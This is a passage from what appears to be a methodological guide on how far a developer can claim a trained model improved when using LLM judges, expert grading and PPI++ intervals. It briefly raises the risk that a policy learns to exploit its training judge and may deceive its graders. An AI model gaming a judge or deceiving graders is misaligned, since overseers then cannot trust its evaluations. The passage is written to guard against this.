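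None of these checks helps if nobody knows the answer and even a long review would miss the error. The developer can then claim only that experts preferred the trained model's work after spending a stated amount of time reviewing it. That may be enough for some purposes, such as an essay that only has to please its readers, but it isn't enough for a safety argument that has to be correct.

### Which claims survive without a step

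Few developers will complete every step for every model. Each omission limits the claim in a different way:

| What is missing | What the remaining evidence can support |
|---|---|
| A written claim and a fixed analysis | A promising result that needs a test on new prompts |
| Separate judges for reward and evaluation | Nothing about quality from the judge's scores alone, though estimates that use expert grades from each checkpoint still stand |
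| All expert grading | The trained model scores higher under this judge |
| Expert grading of the trained model | The trained model is better unless the judge's error rates changed by a stated amount |
| More than about 100 expert grades per checkpoint | A gain of well over ten points, if there is one |
| The judge's error rates for each model | The experts' own result, but no judgment about whether others can reuse the judge |
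| Grading without the rubric | The outputs meet the rubric's criteria better |
| A search of the top-scoring outputs | The average output is better, but the model may sometimes deceive its graders |
| Repeated training runs | This checkpoint is better, but the method may not work again |

The second row holds because PPI++ doesn't require a good judge. A developer could even use the training judge in the evaluation, as long as experts graded a random sample from each checkpoint. If the policy had learned to exploit that judge, the interval would be nearly as wide as with expert grading alone.
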